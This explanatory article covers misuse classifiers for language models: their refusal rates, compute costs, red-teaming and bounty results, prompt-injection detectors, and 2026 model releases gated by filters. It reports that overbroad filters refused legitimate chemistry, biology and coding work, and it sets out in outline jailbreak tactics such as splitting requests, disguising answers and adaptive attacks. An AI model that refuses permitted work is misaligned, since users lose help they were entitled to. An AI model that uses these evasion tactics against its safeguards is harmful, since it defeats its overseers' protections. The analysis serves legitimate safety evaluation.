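Sharma and colleagues tested two classifiers on a tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against a model that had only safety training. The prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

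Scoring every token creates many chances for a false alarm. A harmless answer of 1,000 tokens gets through only if all 1,000 scores stay below the threshold.

### Three versions with very different refusal rates

The 2025 paper's two best-known results come from different systems. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours on one system without finding a universal jailbreak, while the other increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

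| Version | Refusals on real traffic | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four weapon types | About 44% | Human red-teaming |
| Improved, all four weapon types | About 1.74% | Sample of the prompts used against the prototype |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Automated jailbreaks |

About 183 people actively attacked the prototype, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions. None of the 113 reported attempts got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One appeared to succeed, but only because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which no company could accept, so the result is little evidence of how well a usable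 filter would work.

The chemical-weapons version of the filter blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. These attempts used techniques and disguises absent from the training data, but nobody attacked this version by hand. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also caused about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase of about 0.4 percentage points, though the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

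Red-teamers found universal jailbreaks once the thresholds were practical. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later version of the two-classifier design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four jailbreaks each produced answers to every test question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each one.

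### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Some attacks on the two-classifier design split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others made the model word its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute, so they then divided the work into two stages.

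The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe is a linear detector that uses these activations as its features. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier uses about 8 billion.

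Two changes to training reduce the probe's false alarms. The first averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spike has less effect. The second gives each token's error a weight:

weight of token t = e^(average score at t) / sum of e^(average score) over all tokens

The formula puts most of the weight on the tokens that look most harmful in a harmful conversation, so the probe does not have to give a harmless opening a high score. It also heavily penalises any high score in a harmless conversation.

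The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier. As in other staged detectors, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier.

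OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter also sends every ordinary biology question to the second stage, which then has to do more to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Cost, refusals and robustness of the newer versions

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The table counts a jailbreak as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

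| System | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is in compute. The final system needs about 1/40 as much as the exchange classifier and 1/29 as much as the older design.

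Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the new one, according to the paper's table. The abstract and introduction suggest a larger drop because they compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which was an increase measured on a different system and a small sample. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

The small number of successful attacks limits the evidence on robustness. If the final system were no more robust than the older design, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a result at least this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the test questions and payments between rounds.

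Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. The final one withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A refusal rate on real traffic differs from a false-positive rate because it also counts correct refusals. On a million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals. If 100 requests were harmful and the filter caught them all, it would also have refused 400 legitimate requests.

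False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If chemistry and biology questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one in 20 of those questions.

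### Prompt injection and attackers who adapt

Attackers can also use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. Meta's Prompt Guard detectors look for both injections and jailbreaks. In Meta's published results, the first version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% FPR. At the same FPR, the larger model of the second version, released in 2025, caught 97.5%, and the smaller, faster model caught 88.7%.

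Even a 1% FPR can be too high for an AI agent that reads many documents. If an agent reads 200 harmless pages during a task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. At an FPR of 0.05% it is about 10%.

A filter that detects most attacks in a fixed test set may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

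Anthropic's work has the same weakness where it relies on recorded attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 old red-team conversations, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, but the attackers had not been trying to fool a probe. The researchers also used the test data to choose how to weight the probe and classifier, though equal weights did almost as well. The later human red-teaming is stronger evidence because participants could change their approach after each refusal.

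### How misuse filters differ from malware detectors

The proven guarantees for malware detectors depend on a list of changes an attacker can make, such as adding features or altering a limited number of bytes. No comparable list exists for language. A user can translate a question, present it as a story or spread it over several messages, and each version may keep the original meaning.

Attackers face a constraint similar to malware's need to keep working, because the model's answer has to remain useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured how disguising requests affects accuracy, using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one method of disguise and 49% under another. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

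Harm is also a matter of degree in answers about chemistry, which can range from textbook knowledge to detailed instructions, whereas a program either encrypts someone's files or doesn't. Anthropic's researchers score an answer by how many key points it shares with an unguarded model's answer. The results depend on the passing mark. In the 2025 exercise, nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions when the mark was half the detail, but none had more than five when it was full detail. Many of the best scores came from harmless-sounding questions and very long answers, and Sharma and colleagues think those scores overstate how useful the answers were to an attacker.

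Partial success may be of little use to an attacker whose task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. But real steps are not independent, and an attacker who fails at one can try again.

Those repeated attempts are easier to notice than a malware author's, because users of a hosted model have to send every attempt to the company, while a malware author can test privately on a copy of the detector. Suppose the company reviews any account with at least five flags in a month. A typical user who sends 1,000 harmless requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a flag, has about a one in 5,800 chance of a review. A chemist who sends the same number of harmless requests, each with a 1% chance of a flag, has a 97% chance. Account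 reviews rarely affect typical users who are flagged at random, but they can single out legitimate specialists, and attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts.

### False alarms on the models released in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for several subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company set the filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

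A 5% flag rate per session does not necessarily mean that the filter flags requests more often than the 0.05% rate in the January paper. If each request has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests will contain at least one flag. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some filters removed, under the name Mythos 5. Vetting users lets a company avoid false alarms for people with a legitimate need without loosening the filter for everyone.

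Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. In response, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it does not measure resistance to new ones. Anthropic said in its announcement that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

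*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after a change in August, though virology and toxicology remained off limits. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, and it said the new version still generally caught harmful requests. Many of the earlier false alarms therefore probably came from overly broad rules, a problem that raising the threshold would not have fixed.

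Sending a flagged request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, but it can still lower performance on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two September releases with identical weights and different filters. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity filters flagged tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker fallback model, so that model needs adequate protection too.

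Outsiders struggle to check such figures. One anonymous project, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, counted how often Fable 5 refused harmless exam questions. But Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time without changing the model, so any outside measurement may soon be outdated.

### Releases that wait for better filters

Filters now influence when companies release models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it could not offer the model to the public because hackers might use it. Fable 5 followed in June, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes it as the guarded version of Mythos.

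In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted passage gives no detection rate or FPR for that standard.

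A more capable model can do more damage each time a harmful request gets through, so its filter has to miss fewer such requests. A company can achieve that with its existing filter by lowering the threshold, which also means refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic did something close to this when it launched Fable 5. The November pause avoids some of those extra refusals but delays the new models for everyone.
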